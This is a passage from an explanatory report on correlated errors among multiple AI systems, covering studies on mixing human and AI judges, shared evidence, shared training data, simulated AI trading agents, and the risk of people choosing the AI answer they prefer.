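Sasahara and colleagues recommend that a system presenting several AI answers tell users how much disagreement to expect. They have not yet tested whether this helps. It could reassure users who see an ordinary amount of disagreement and help them notice when there is unusually little.

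### Mixing people into a group of AI systems

If AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, people may be a better source of variety than another system. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared people with AI systems on a test in which some news headlines were real and others had two groups swapped, such as men and women. The people had judged the headlines without AI in an earlier experiment. The 18 AI systems were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

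The AI systems were individually more accurate than people, at about 61% compared with 55%, but they were far more alike in which cases they got right or wrong. The researchers measured this similarity with Yule's *Q*, which compares the cases where two judges are both right or both wrong with the cases where only one is right. *Q* is 0 if the judges are independent and 1 if one judge's errors all fall within the other's. It averaged 0.855 for pairs of AI systems and 0.387 for pairs of people.

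*Q* gives higher numbers than the error correlation used so far. At these accuracies, the average *Q* corresponds to a correlation of very roughly 0.55 for the AI systems and 0.2 for the people. By the effective-number formula, eight of the AI systems were equivalent to fewer than two independent judges, and eight of the people were equivalent to more than three.

The next table shows the accuracy of groups of eight. The simple average gives every member equal weight. The other method uses headlines with known answers to set each member's weight on each topic.

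| Group of eight | Simple average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| AI systems | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and AI systems | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| AI systems with the best general test scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and those AI systems | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Simply averaging the judgements of people and randomly chosen AI systems gave slightly worse results than using AI alone, because the people were less accurate. Mixing helped when the AI systems were strong or when the method gave more weight to whoever was more reliable on each topic. Few organisations have enough cases with known answers to learn such weights. The test also used only one set of headlines.

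The benefit also depended on the people forming their opinions alone. If the four of them had first asked a chatbot about each headline, their opinions might only have repeated the chatbot's.

### Giving each system different evidence

Several AI systems may fail together because they all received the same bad document. *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested this with eight AI services on 1,677 tasks, such as arithmetic and extracting facts from text. Each task contained a planted error that the services had to detect and correct exactly. In one condition, all eight received the same error, and in the other, each received an error drawn at random from the same pool.

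| | Separate errors | Same error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure to repair | 59.23% | 59.91% | +0.68 points (interval −0.12 to 1.45) |
| At least four of eight fail | 69.65% | 68.99% | −0.66 points |
| All eight fail | 4.59% | 6.98% | +2.39 points (interval 0.95 to 3.82) |

Average performance barely changed, but the number of tasks on which nobody made the repair rose from 77 to 117, an increase that an organisation tracking only the average would have missed.

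The study did not meet its own criteria for success. Its main analysis weighted the tasks differently from the plan, and before collecting data, the researchers skipped a check that the study would have failed. The comparisons in the table were not part of the main analysis. A service could fail the strict test of an exact repair and still give the right final answer. The measure of overlap in wrong final answers was not clearly higher when the services shared an error. The result is therefore a plausible illustration of how shared evidence causes joint misses, but it needs repeating.

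Giving the services separate evidence did not make their failures independent. If services that fail 59% of the time failed independently and all tasks were equally hard for them, all eight would fail together on at most 1.5% of tasks. All eight failed together on 4.6% of tasks, even when each received its own error.

### What more models cannot fix

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines whether several firms that share a single set of training data can still produce models that rarely all misjudge the same person. Cohen and colleagues compare this with an ideal in which each of *k* models learns from its own data. In that case, if each model has a probability *q* of misjudging a particular person, all *k* do so with probability qᵏ.

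Their positive result concerns learning methods that make some random choices. Suppose that, with those choices held fixed, two different samples of data from the same population would lead to the same prediction about the person at least 99% of the time. The method's errors then come mostly from its random choices and not from the data, so running it again offers a real second chance. More generally, let ρ be the highest probability that the two predictions differ, here 1%. If *q* is below one-half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the firms' data are such that:

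P(all *k* models misjudge the person) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With *q* = 10%, ρ = 1% and three models, the bound is (0.2 + 0.1)³, or 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of the data sets the firms might have drawn. Three models with separate data would all fail 0.1% of the time. Rerunning the method on shared data therefore gives a much weaker guarantee, though still a better one than relying on a single model.

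The negative result concerns the qualified applicants mentioned earlier, whose group is missing from the data. If one in 1,000 people belongs to this group, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and training more models on that sample does not change this. Sampling 5,000 people instead lowers the chance to 0.7%.

Cohen and colleagues also consider splitting the data in half between two models. Each model is weaker than one trained on all the data, but the theoretical guarantee against both being wrong is stronger than the guarantee against the single model being wrong. This assumes that one of the rules the models can learn is always correct. The theorems apply to yes-or-no classification and do not directly describe chatbots, and the paper leaves models built on a common pretrained base to later work. Still, the negative result is a reason to doubt that five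 chatbots will recognise a type of equipment that rarely appears in their common training data.

### When the problem is timing

Variety in AI systems does little if something else makes people act together. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026; not the Kohli who tested nine AI judges) simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents form views about shares, apply rules that limit each client's risk, and trade. One provider starts with about 80% of the clients. The table shows how several changes affected the agents' market-wide selling in their worst weeks.

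| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | None detectable (0%, give or take 5) |
| More personal views for each client | 3% to 6% more |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% less |
| Different risk limits for different clients | 52% less |
| Spread trades, different limits and a cap on selling | 63% less |

Different views mostly lead clients to sell one share and buy another, which leaves the market as a whole about where it was. The large falls come from the agents' risk rules. When prices swing, every client's agent sells a little of everything at the same moment, whichever company built the agent. The agents can all act alike in this way without anyone being wrong, so this is not correlated error.

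Variety among providers helped when one provider was wrong. The market fell by 1.05% after false information reached the provider with 80% of the clients, but by only 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. When it reached all providers, their number made almost no difference (the market fell by 1.22% with the dominant provider and 1.28% with ten equal ones).

These results come from a simulation with 20 shares. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and no professional traders step in to buy when prices fall too far. Saurabh Kohli had to assume how much of the market the agents hold, because large-scale data on such trading do not yet exist. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the distinction between varied opinions and varied timing is useful elsewhere.

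At the plant, for example, staggering the reviews could keep one deadline from pushing all three reviewers towards the summary at once, without any change of AI system. In the joint-miss model, that shared pressure raised joint misses from 2.2% to 3.7%.

### Weaker sources, confusion and choosing the answer one likes

Whether the second- and third-best AI systems are worth using depends on which hazards they catch. Suppose the plant's best system omits 5% of hazards and two alternatives omit 10% and 15%. As in the joint-miss model, reviewers follow their summary 70% of the time and miss 20% of hazards when they read the file.

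| AI systems | Each reviewer misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| All share the best system | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Each has a different system, with independent omissions | 9.5%, 13% and 16.5% | 0.2% |
| Each has a different system, but the weaker ones also omit everything the best one does | 9.5%, 13% and 16.5% | 2.4% |

Adding the weaker systems helps a lot if their omissions are independent of the best system's, but only does harm if they miss everything it misses and more. Real systems probably fall between these cases. The plant could find out by running all three on old files and counting how many of the best system's omissions the others catch, which matters more than their overall scores. Abels and Lenaerts likewise found that adding weaker systems to their AI groups lowered accuracy when the new systems resembled those already present.

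More sources also take longer to read and are harder to reconcile, as the three-to-two splits showed. Reviewers don't all need to see every answer, however. Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulation suggests that people can share one well-combined source and keep most of the benefit, as long as the combination doesn't discard a warning that only one source gives.

The most troubling drawback of consulting several systems is that people can choose the answer they prefer. Suppose a valve is faulty, and each of three AI systems has an independent 20% chance of calling it sound. A manager who wants to restart operations asks one system after another and stops at the first favourable reply. The chance that at least one system calls the valve sound is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the systems all made identical errors, it would be only 20%. Independence makes the outcome worse here because each new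 system is another chance to get the wrong answer.

The same three systems would let the fault through only 0.8% of the time if any one warning were enough to stop the restart. But if each system raises a false alarm on 10% of sound valves, at least one will do so on 27% of them. A plant could accept this where testing the valve is quick, and require more agreement where it is slow. In either case, someone should settle the list of sources and the rule for combining them before anyone sees an answer, and the manager should not be able to drop a source because its answer is inconvenient.
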